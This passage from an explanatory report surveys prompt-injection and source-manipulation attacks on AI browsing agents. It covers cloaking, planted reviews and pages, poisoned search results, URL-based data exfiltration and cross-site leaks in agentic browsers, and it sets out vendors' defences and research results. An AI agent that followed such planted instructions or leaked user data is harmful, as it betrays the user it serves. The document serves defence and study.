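A shop's pages can include other people's content besides customer reviews. Google's Chrome security team also warns of injections in iframes, which display content from another site, such as an advert.

A single score for the shop averages all these authors. Suppose the shop has a million reviews and ten are hostile, so that 99.999% are clean. If an attacker targets agents shopping for heat pumps by putting all ten on the best-selling model, nearly every such agent at the shop may read one, even though the shop's score would still be excellent.

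Scoring each reviewer separately would avoid the averaging but leave very little evidence for each score. Many customers write only one or two reviews, and someone with a bad record could open a new account, as spammers did with free blogs.

### Showing agents a different page

A rating service also has to assume that an agent will receive the same page the service examined, but a site can recognise its visitors and send them different pages, a practice called cloaking. The site could send a normal page to the rating service and the agent's user, and add an injection only to the agent's copy. The site's record would stay clean, and the user would see nothing wrong if they opened the same address.

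Websites can easily recognise agents. Many agents give their name in the User-Agent, a line of text that a program sends when it requests a page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists other signs, such as traces of the software that controls the browser, unnatural mouse movements and forms filled in instantly. Copies of the same agent also look much alike, whereas people use a wide variety of devices and settings.

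Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites treat agents differently. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites both as an ordinary Chrome browser and under the name that OpenAI's ChatGPT uses, changing nothing else. They made the Chrome request several times to learn how much each page changed by itself. About 74% of sites sent the same page to both, 21% refused the supposed agent, and 5% sent it something different.

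Most of the differences were not aimed at AI. An invented research bot received altered pages from 2.9% of sites, compared with 4.6% for a bot using the ChatGPT name, and some sites send any program a simpler version. After checking the added text by hand, the researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they did not send to browsers. Three offered documentation or an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave agents a page with a bank's sponsored text, which it did not send to ordinary browsers or to the persona using the name of Google's search crawler.

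Deliberate cloaking against agents therefore seems rare on popular sites, though the study could have missed some of it. The method compared text, so it would not have detected a changed image, and it could miss a changed price or link if the surrounding text stayed the same. A site could also show its altered page only to agents whose identity it can verify, and the researchers could test only one such agent, Anthropic's. Shops altered pages more often than the average site, at 7.5%.

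The refusals may affect agents' safety more than the alterations do. Between 18 and 21% of the most popular sites refused agents that fetch pages on a user's behalf, compared with only 8 to 11% of sites ranked between 10,000 and one million. An agent turned away from a well-known shop may go to a lesser-known one, and the census found more injections on lower-ranked sites. Agents from large companies have less of this problem. Sites can recognise Anthropic's own fetcher by its network address, and they served it 77% of the pages they had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

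### Why a score that works for email works less well here

When an agent opens a page over an encrypted connection, the site's certificate shows that the page came from that domain, much as SPF and DKIM do for email. Authenticating the domain therefore isn't the main obstacle. An email usually has one sender who is responsible for all of it, but a certificate doesn't show who wrote a particular review on a page. As with email, a domain can also pass to a new owner and keep its good reputation, and a link on a rated page may redirect the agent to an unrated one.

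The web also provides much less evidence per source. In 2006, most domains that sent mail to Gmail were clearly good or clearly bad, so a few dozen messages were enough to tell them apart. The census covered an average of only 48 pages per host. If a rating service checked 48 random pages and found no injection, up to 6% of the site's future pages could still contain one, at 95% confidence, assuming the site didn't change. To show that a site was no worse than the web's average of one page in 124,000, the service would need about 370,000 clean pages in a row.

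Even a thousand agents reading the same clean page don't show that the rest of the website is safe, and a stranger may add a comment to that page tomorrow. Each new email, by contrast, gives more evidence of how its sender behaves.

User reports kept Gmail's scores accurate because recipients could see the spam and report it. In the census, 87% of the injections were invisible to people, including those in headers and in comments in the page's code, so an agent's user would rarely have anything to report.

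Detectors could send reports to a rating service instead, but if the service trusted flags as unreliable as those from Perplexity's classifier, it could give honest sites bad scores. Even Unit 42's article might get a bad score, since it contains examples of injections and a note addressed to AI agents.

Mistakes also do more harm with agents than with email. Gmail could deliver some mail from an unknown sender and wait for complaints, because most unwanted messages waste only a moment of the recipient's time, although a convincing phishing email can do far worse. If a rating service needed 100 hijacked agents before it marked down a site, and each agent had sent the $5,000 that one of Unit 42's pages demanded, the losses would have reached $500,000 before the rating changed.

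Smaller thefts cost each victim less but are harder for a rating service to detect. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen payments of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Many users would never notice a $3 charge for a software licence, so the rating service would receive few complaints.

### What a browser maker could add

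A company with a widely used browser could supply some of the missing evidence. Chrome has billions of users, so Google could learn about far more pages than a small agent developer. Google could also examine the copy of a page that the agent received, so a site couldn't fool it by sending a clean copy to a crawler. Chen, Chen and Karray suggest that AI search services also fetch each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy.

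According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Expands Edge’s Scareware Blocker to Shield More Users from Online Scams*, the Edge browser's scareware blocker uses a small model on the user's computer to recognise full-screen scam pages. Edge can alert SmartScreen as soon as the blocker detects one. Once SmartScreen confirms the scam, it can block the site for all Edge users within minutes. Microsoft says that in early tests the blocker protected users hours or days before the same scams reached global blocklists.

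A similar system for injections could work well against an attacker who uses one site on many agents, but less well against one who has many sites. Unit 42 listed the fake running-shoe blog in March 2026, and in July Zscaler connected it to nine other sites through the same GitHub account. Blocking only the blog would have left the others available.

A browser could also give different parts of a page different scores. It tracks which domain supplied each iframe, so it could score an advert separately from the shop around it. Reviews are harder to separate because they usually come from the shop's own server with the rest of the page. The shop could label each review with its author's account and history, but the browser maker can't supply that information without the shop's help.

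## How do language models weigh a source against what it says?

Even without a reputation service, an agent gives some sources more weight than others, because its model learned about newspapers, journals and shops during training. Nobody writes these preferences down, so researchers have to test for them, usually by keeping the content the same and changing only the source's name.

### Conflicting facts from invented sources

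*Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 openly available models on contradictions about invented people, buildings, products and other things. Each prompt contained two small tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose the right value. The researchers also invented the sources: government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users. Because the models couldn't already know the facts or the sources, they could base their choice only on the type of source.

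The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed a model's choice. Suppose two tables give an invented heat pump's noise level as 52 and 58 decibels. With no sources named, the model gives 52 a probability of 55%, perhaps only because that table comes first. When the researchers attribute the first table to a government agency and the second to a social media user, the probability rises to 75%. The increase of 20 percentage points is the model's preference for the agency. The researchers ran 7,440 such conflicts with the tables in both orders and averaged the results.

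All 13 models favoured a claim with any kind of source over one without a source. Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with named people and social media users at the bottom. Every model also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age or academic title had only a weak effect.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, even when neither table had a source. A careful reader might have chosen that option, because the two tables were equally plausible.

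### Repeating a claim

The researchers next set a government agency against social media users and varied how often the users' claim appeared.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |

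All 13 models switched to the social media claim whenever the table appeared twice, but they mostly stayed with the agency's claim when the two users shared one table.

This is nearly the reverse of how evidence should work. Suppose the agency is right 90% of the time and each user 60% of the time. If the agency and one user give different values, and one of the two must be correct, the agency's value has an 86% chance of being right. A second user who checked independently and agreed with the first would lower that to 80%. A second copy of the first user's table should leave it at 86%, because it adds no new evidence.

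An agent on the web is likely to find many such copies, like those of the guessed founding date in *LaunderBench*. But the experiment used identical tables, so it doesn't show how much weight a model would give a paraphrased copy.

Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them helped only a little. The effect weakened, but in most cases the models still didn't return to their original ranking of sources.

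Fine-tuning worked better on the one model they tried, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

Here D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are and is zero when they match. If the teacher gives a newspaper's figure a 70% probability when each table appears once, the student has to learn to give it 70% even when the rival table appears twice. The first term keeps the student from losing its other preferences.

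The training examples used newspapers and named people, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction, from 45.9 points to 9.55, was in conflicts between an agency's claim and one with no source. The model's original preference for the agency also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5. Against social media users, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

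### Real names on the same content

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real news outlets, research journals and online shops. Real sources can show what a model has learned about the *New York Times* or Amazon, which invented ones can't. The researchers gave a model two news stories with the same meaning, labelled them with different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They did much the same with research papers and products. A model that judged only the content would choose each source about half the time.

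The larger models tested, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Microsoft's Phi-4, showed the strongest preferences between sources, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models showed little preference. Preferences varied more among news outlets than among journals or shops. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources in a similar order.

The models' choice of source often depended sensibly on the topic. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics shop Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but 51% for groceries. Other choices were odd. For computational linguistics papers, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a machine translation conference.

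A source's credentials had a less consistent effect. Khan and colleagues replaced some names with follower counts or founding dates. Some models favoured sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to prefer fewer followers when asked directly, but it gave more weight to higher counts when it chose between stories. Models often reacted differently to an outlet's age in years than to its founding year, though both give the same information. Only the h5-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal, had a consistent effect throughout.

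A developer can't learn a model's preferences just by asking. In 38 of 195 comparisons in *Whose Facts Win?*, a model stated a significant preference for one kind of source but favoured the other when facts conflicted.

Khan and colleagues also tested models on real articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names shifted the models' choices noticeably, and the models chose right-leaning stories more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

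Prompts worked well when they gave the model something to look for. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. It may be easier to add a criterion than to remove a preference the model already has.

Both studies appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Because preferences were stronger in larger models, today's much more capable models probably have them too, though they may rank sources differently. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models built from the same base model but then trained differently.

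### Borrowing a trusted name

In these experiments, the source's name was only text in the prompt, with no proof that it was genuine. The models' choices also depended partly on how the name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck, which it apparently didn't connect to the full name.

In this case a real organisation lost credibility because the model didn't recognise it. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit the same weakness with a name that resembles a trusted one. They did not test such impostors, but a company called Podqi has looked for them in current chatbots' shopping advice.

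Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and what their regional websites were. As Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Some of these sites impersonated retailers, including ones that had closed, and others sold imitations. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

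Smaller brands were the most likely to lose their place to a scam site. A model has probably read less about them, so it may have little to check a false address against. For the same reason, a small heat-pump manufacturer would be easier to impersonate than a famous one.

### Models' ratings of news sites

Experts have rated the reliability of thousands of news sites, which gives researchers an outside standard for checking a model's ratings. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models from 2024 to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites between 0 and 1, given their domain names. The models could also report a site as unknown. The researchers compared the scores with a list that combined six sets of expert ratings.

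Rank correlation is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation was 0.50 between a model and the experts and 0.79 between two models. A developer who asks a second model to confirm the first one's rating will therefore often get agreement, even when both differ from the experts.

Larger models more often responded that they lacked information about an unpopular site, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Shared initials alone can apparently lead a model to give a site another organisation's reputation.

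By default, all nine models' ratings also favoured liberal outlets. Giving a model the role of a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings in favour of outlets with matching politics. An agent that knows its user's politics might shift its ratings in the same way, though Yang and Menczer tested only assigned roles.

A newer result looks much better, but it comes from only eight news brands. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.00) between a vision-language model's preferences and the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that assesses news outlets.

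### Ratings and badges in a shop

A shopping agent usually knows nothing about a seller except what the shop displays. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test which of these details affect what an agent buys. An agent saw eight versions of a product, such as a washing machine or a stapler, and had to buy one. The researchers shuffled the products, changed their prices and ratings, and assigned badges at random. The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after each change if it would otherwise choose it 10% of the time. The row for reviews is calculated from the study's published coefficients.

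| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

No product had earned its "Overall Pick" badge, but the badge roughly doubled a product's chance of being selected by GPT-4.1 and raised it even more with the other two models. With Gemini, a seller could have raised a badged product's price by 138% without losing sales. The agents couldn't check the badge, and on an honest shop's website it might well be good evidence. The experiment shows how much an agent's purchase depends on the shop's honesty, but not whether an agent would believe a seller who typed "Overall Pick" into a product description.

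Sellers can influence ratings more directly by buying fake reviews, a practice that long predates AI shopping agents. If a heat pump has 100 reviews averaging 4.4 stars, 20 fake five-star reviews would raise the average to 4.5. By the estimates above, that would raise the chance that GPT-4.1 selects the heat pump from 10% to about 20%, not counting the effect of the extra reviews.

Allouah and colleagues also had another model rewrite one product's description in each category without inventing features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in the rest it produced large gains for the seller, including 21.8 percentage points for a mousepad.

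The models also chose products in the top row more often, and telling them to ignore position barely reduced this preference. Telling them to prioritise price did reduce the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, as one might expect from Khan and colleagues' results with Amazon sellers.

### Pages planted to change an answer

The experiments so far give the sources directly to the model, but on the live web, a planted page first has to turn up in a search. In early 2026, a BBC journalist planted a false article online that called him a champion hot-dog eater, and chatbots found it. According to the account in the Namibian Sun (2026), Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated the claim, while Claude was not fooled. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so he added "this is not satire" to it, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. This was one person's informal test,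 but it suggests that a page's own claim to be genuine can sometimes make chatbots trust it more.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger test on ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and China's Doubao. They invented a concept, wrote articles about it and used ordinary accounts to post them on sites the services already cited often. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days. Once a service had cited one, it did so again in an average of 62.9% of its later answers about the concept, and 32.2% of those answers contained details the researchers had planted.

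These services had nothing else to read about the concept, so using the articles was hardly a failure to weigh sources. When the topic was a matter of opinion that others had already written about, only three services cited the planted articles, and the planted details appeared in just 3.5% of those services' answers after the first citation. An invented product also got into only three services' answers, 4.7% of which included its details.

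The choice of site seemed to matter more than the number of posts. Liu and colleagues wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known places and put one article from each pair on a site that the services often cited. That article was the first to appear in an answer every time. On the rarely cited sites, it took at least 20 posts to get noticed, and 40 posts on a self-run blog got no citation within a week. Part of this may be due to the search engine, which determines which pages the language model sees.

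Posting more articles on a well-cited site increased citations, with diminishing returns. One article on the Chinese portal Sohu got 24 citations across the ten services, while 20 articles about another invented topic got 128. Since the topics differed, the number of articles may not explain the whole increase.

Companies already sell this as a service. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote an invented research method, and within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts on five sites. Within an hour of publication, the chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the false details. In a separate test, Doubao was still citing planted articles four days after they were deleted.

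An attacker can also add a sentence to a page that agents already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this attack in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), using agents that run many searches and write a long report. To avoid changing the live web, they altered the search results before the agent received them. In one example, they added 12 words to the summary of a Reddit thread, recommending a made-up Mexican restaurant near Austin. The agent called the restaurant "highly recommended" in its report and cited Reddit.

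When a search returned the altered text, as few as 13 planted words on one page put the promoted name in 38 to 51% of reports. When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead, the planted text made up at most 4% of the thread, and 30 to 53% of reports still mentioned the name. The planted text contained no injected command for a detector to find.

Running more searches gave less protection than one might expect, because the searches often returned the same pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions on a product comparison. Removing all user-generated content stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

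### Where a better source exists

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the falsehood.

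Two months later, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation-tracking organisation GDI, reported almost the opposite. GDI examined answers on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large gave 128 answers each, and about 70% of each model's answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites.

In July, before either of these tests came out, the think tank Demos reported more mixed results. It examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, 52% of the answers rebutted the claims, about one in six supported or amplified them, and 31% used them without saying where they came from.

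The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Reporters had covered the shelling of a famous monastery, so a model that preferred established news organisations could find an accurate report. GDI's subjects often had no such coverage, and preferring good sources doesn't help when only bad ones have written about a subject. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when their planted details spread much more easily for an invented concept than for a subject with existing coverage.

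A model's preference for well-known sources is often useful. If two articles have the same content, the publisher is the only evidence for choosing between them, so it is reasonable to choose the one from the better publisher. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether models should have such preferences.

A source's name is also less useful when it is often forged. Suppose a government laboratory's figures are right 90% of the time, but half of the pages that use its name are forgeries, and only 10% of the forgeries are right. A figure under that name would then be right 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the social media user. A model that learned to trust the laboratory from genuine documents would still favour the laboratory's name over the user's.

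An audit could measure how a model responds to names and repetition, but the results might not hold after the next update. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the official release favoured those in the top row. A seller could have lost sales when the model changed, even if the product, its price and its reviews stayed the same.

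## What protections do browsing agents use now?

A language model may trust a familiar name or a repeated claim too much, so companies that make browsing agents add checks outside the model. The table lists the checks that four companies describe, grouped by what each check examines.

| Agent | Judging the source | Judging the content | Checking or limiting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Microsoft Edge | List of popular sites, user approval for others, SmartScreen | Scanner for hostile text | Check that a site fits the task; no access to saved passwords |
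| Gemini in Chrome | Safe Browsing (Google's service for blocking dangerous sites), list of sensitive sites | Injection classifier on every page | Separate model that can veto actions; limits on which sites the agent may use |
| ChatGPT | None when fetching pages automatically | Training to refuse planted instructions | Check that a URL is already public; confirmation before sending private data |
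| Claude in Chrome | Blocked categories of site, employers' allow-lists | Probes on whatever the agent reads | Classifier that compares each action with the user's request |

### Edge: approved sites first

Microsoft released a preview of its browsing agent, Actions in Edge, in October 2025. In the default "Balanced" mode, the agent could freely use sites on a curated list but needed the user's approval for any other. In "Strict" mode, the user had to approve every site. SmartScreen blocked known scam sites, and the agent could not click past its warning page.

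Edge marked all web text as untrusted, including text from sites on the list, and scanned it with Prompt Shields, Microsoft's injection detector. A second model checked whether the agent was drifting from its task. In Microsoft's example, an agent is booking a table, and Edge pauses to ask whether Wikipedia is related to the task, even though Wikipedia has a good reputation.

The preview also disabled saved passwords, form data, downloads and changes to site permissions, such as camera access. A hostile page therefore couldn't get the agent to use these features, however convincing its text was.

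Microsoft has since renamed its Copilot browsing feature and begun offering it to paying subscribers in the United States. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* describes the sites where the agent needs no approval as "popular, commonly trusted websites", although popularity is weaker evidence of safety for shops than for most sites. The "Light" setting lets the agent act on most sites without asking. Copilot also uses the browser's cookies, so it is signed in to any site where the user is signed in. Approving a shop can therefore give the agent access to the user's account there.

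The business version is stricter. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) describes a limited preview, announced in May, in which the agent works only on sites the employer's IT department has chosen. Microsoft's earlier *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) recommended starting with a short list. A list is practical for an employee who fills in forms on the same three sites every week, but the homeowner can't list the useful heat-pump blogs before the agent has found them.

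### Chrome: limits on where the agent can act

Google launched auto browse, Chrome's AI agent, on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Parker had explained its design the month before in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025). A planning model reads pages and proposes actions, and Google assumes that a page may fool it. While the planner works, a classifier scans each page for prompt injections and can stop actions that are based on hostile text. Chrome also has protections that don't depend on recognising such text.

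One of these limits the agent to certain origins. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, so the shop and the manufacturer have different origins. For each task, a gating function that receives no web content selects the relevant origins. The full design has one set of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type.

On the heat-pump errand, the agent might be allowed to read the manufacturer's site and the blog but act only on the shop's site. If the agent followed an instruction in a review to enter the homeowner's address on an unrelated site, the browser would block it. The browser would also keep the model from seeing the text of any advert from an origin outside both sets.

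Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. In August, Berschadski (2026) repeated the general principle in *Future Mode Part 2* but did not say whether Google had added the set of read-only origins.

Before Chrome carries out an action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic approves or vetoes it. The critic compares the user's goal with metadata about the proposed action. It doesn't receive the raw text of the page, so an attacker can't use that text to give it instructions. After a veto, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

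The critic's isolation also limits what it can catch. Suppose a false review leads the planner to choose a noisier heat pump from the same shop. The critic would probably see only that the agent was adding a heat pump to the basket, as the homeowner had asked. The origin limits wouldn't help either, because the shop's origin would already be on the list.

Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent opens sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. The choice of sites reflects how much harm an agent could do there rather than how likely the site is to be hostile. The agent therefore needs confirmation to open a respected bank's site but may not need it for an unknown heat-pump blog.

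According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may ask the user to take over for paying, accepting terms or creating an account, and is meant to ask before submitting forms or sending messages. The homeowner would then see the seller and price before paying, but perhaps not the review that led to Gemini's choice. Google warns that these safeguards can fail and holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

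### OpenAI: checking the whole URL

An agent can leak a secret just by requesting a web page, because the site's server receives the full URL. Suppose a planted review tells a homeowner's agent to load an image from attacker.example/collect?home=14-Elm-Road. Even if no image exists, the attacker can read the homeowner's address in the server's log. The request may run in the background, so the homeowner won't notice it.

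OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that prevents this:

1. An independent crawler explores the public web and records the URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact URL in the crawler's records.
3. If it finds a match, the agent can load the page. The manufacturer's public specification page would normally pass.
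4. If there is no match, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the URL.

The crawler is very unlikely to have encountered a URL containing the homeowner's address, because the agent has just composed that URL from a private conversation. The check would stop the request even if the attacker's site had a perfect reputation and no detector had flagged the page's text.

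A list of trusted domains would be less safe, because many honest sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere. Suppose the shop's server forwards anyone who opens shop.example/go?to= to whatever URL follows the equals sign. An attacker could put the whole attacker.example URL there, with the homeowner's address in it. A check of only the first domain would allow the request because the shop is trusted, and the shop's server would then redirect the agent to the attacker. The exact-URL check would block the first request, because the crawler would not have seen that URL.

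OpenAI also objects that a trusted list would produce frequent warnings, which can teach people to click through without reading.

The guarantee covers only quiet leaks through the URL. OpenAI says that a page the agent is allowed to open may still contain false information, harmful instructions or content meant to deceive the user. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that an agent can still leak small amounts of information by choosing which public URLs to open.

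Other companies have adopted similar restrictions. Chrome lets its model generate only known, public URLs. Willison (2026) reports that researchers used Claude's web_fetch tool, which is separate from Anthropic's browser agent, to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links inside fetched pages.

By March 2026, OpenAI was using a mechanism called Safe Url in its Atlas browser and Deep Research agent. When information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, ChatGPT either shows it to the user for approval or blocks the transmission.

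In June, OpenAI also began offering a much stricter option to personal accounts (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, this option restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and shopping agents. This blocks many ways of leaking data, but the homeowner could no longer use ChatGPT to order the heat pump. A planted instruction in a stored page could still distort ChatGPT's advice about which one to buy.

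### Anthropic: checking each action against the request

Anthropic's agent is a browser extension that works with the user's existing logins. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two of its protections, injection probes and an action classifier. When a probe detects a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion. The classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match, so Anthropic now lets Claude act without asking for approval at every step.

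Unlike Chrome's critic, the classifier can use the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. A screenshot could show that a button labelled "Continue" confirms an order, which might not be clear from metadata. But it could also contain text the attacker wrote, so using it may make the check easier to manipulate.

Users can still choose to approve each action themselves, or they can choose "Skip all approvals", in which case nothing checks Claude's actions automatically. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that in every mode Claude may not make purchases, create accounts or carry out instructions found in emails or web content. The homeowner would therefore have to place the order.

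The ban on web instructions works only if the model or a classifier recognises that an instruction came from a page.

This design relies less on the site's identity, but Anthropic still blocks adult and piracy sites, requires permission for financial ones and lets employers set their own lists. It also advises users to start with trusted sites and avoid unfamiliar ones or those with user-generated content from unknown sources. A user who followed that advice strictly would keep the agent off the shop's review page.

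The safeguards that Anthropic had in November 2025 did little against strong attacks. Anthropic later built a test from attacks by professional security testers. In that test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with those safeguards and 17.6% without them.

Newer models did better on the same test. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5. With the probes and the action classifier, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

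### What outside researchers found

A long-standing browser rule called the same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading data on another. An agent can get around this rule by reading one site and typing what it read into another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built harmless test sites and asked each agent to read pages, fill in text boxes and follow instructions on a page.

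| Agent | Read a frame from another site | Read a password hidden by dots | Typed text at the user's request | Typed text at the page's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave, Edge and Firefox | No | No | No | No |

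Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that one site could steal data from another in Atlas. In one version, a page took content from a frame inside it, and in the other, a frame took content from the page around it, as a hostile advert on the shop's website might. Chrome, Claude and Comet also had the access this attack needs, but their models did not follow the researchers' simple injections. In those browsers, the separation between sites depended on how well the model resisted injection.

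The test of whether the agent would follow a page's instructions was easier for the attacker than a real injection, because the user's own prompt told the agent to follow them. The researchers weren't trying to develop sophisticated injections. OpenAI declined their report, saying it did not contain a full end-to-end attack.

Chrome's ability to read frames from other sites fits Google's statement that it had shipped only the simpler origin limits. The Edge results are less informative about Edge's site list, because the version of Copilot that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested couldn't act on pages at all, according to its responses. Copilot did read tabs from different sites without asking permission. Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the study, but the researchers published their prompts and test sites, so others can repeat it.

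Some agents also carried facts from one site to another through their memory of past chats. After visiting several test pages about a fictional woman named Alice, Comet could list all the animals she liked. False claims could enter an agent's memory the same way, even from a page that contains no instructions. If the homeowner's agent read a false noise figure, it might repeat the figure weeks later with no record that it came from a rival's website.

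The paper advised users to avoid agentic browsers for the time being, and some of the products have since changed. Anthropic's safety guidance at the time described banking sites as blocked entirely, but Claude now asks for permission. Anthropic has also added the classifier that checks each action.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, found a similar problem. It treats the chat, outside servers, individual websites and the wider internet as separate zones of trust, and traces the vulnerabilities to data passing between them without adequate controls.

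In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five agentic browsers and six language models on fifty combinations of page types. The agents often moved data between sites without authorisation, sometimes with no attacker involved. For instance, if a user asks an agent to write a summary of a page in one of that page's text boxes, the agent might include private text from another site's frame.

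Wang and colleagues' remedy, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and applies the same label to any text the agent derives from it. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin and asks the user to approve any mismatch. It reduced violations in their benchmark to zero, added 2 to 6% to running time and had no significant effect on how well the agent completed ordinary tasks.

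SOPGuard protects data that moves between sites, but it depends on users reading the warnings. It wouldn't stop an agent from copying a homeowner's address from a shop's account page into a public review on the same site if both pages had the same origin.

### Giving web text no authority

CaMeL, a research system from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates the model that plans a task from the model that reads outside text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose the homeowner asks an agent to order the X7 heat pump from a named shop if it costs less than £3,000. The planning model sees only this request and the available tools, and writes a short program along these lines:

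```
page = open_page(shop, "X7")
price = read_number(page, "price in pounds")
if price < 3000:
    order("X7", seller=shop, deliver_to=home_address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the page and passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can return only a number. Instructions in a review on the page to use a different seller and delivery address may fool the second model, but that model can't change either one in the program.

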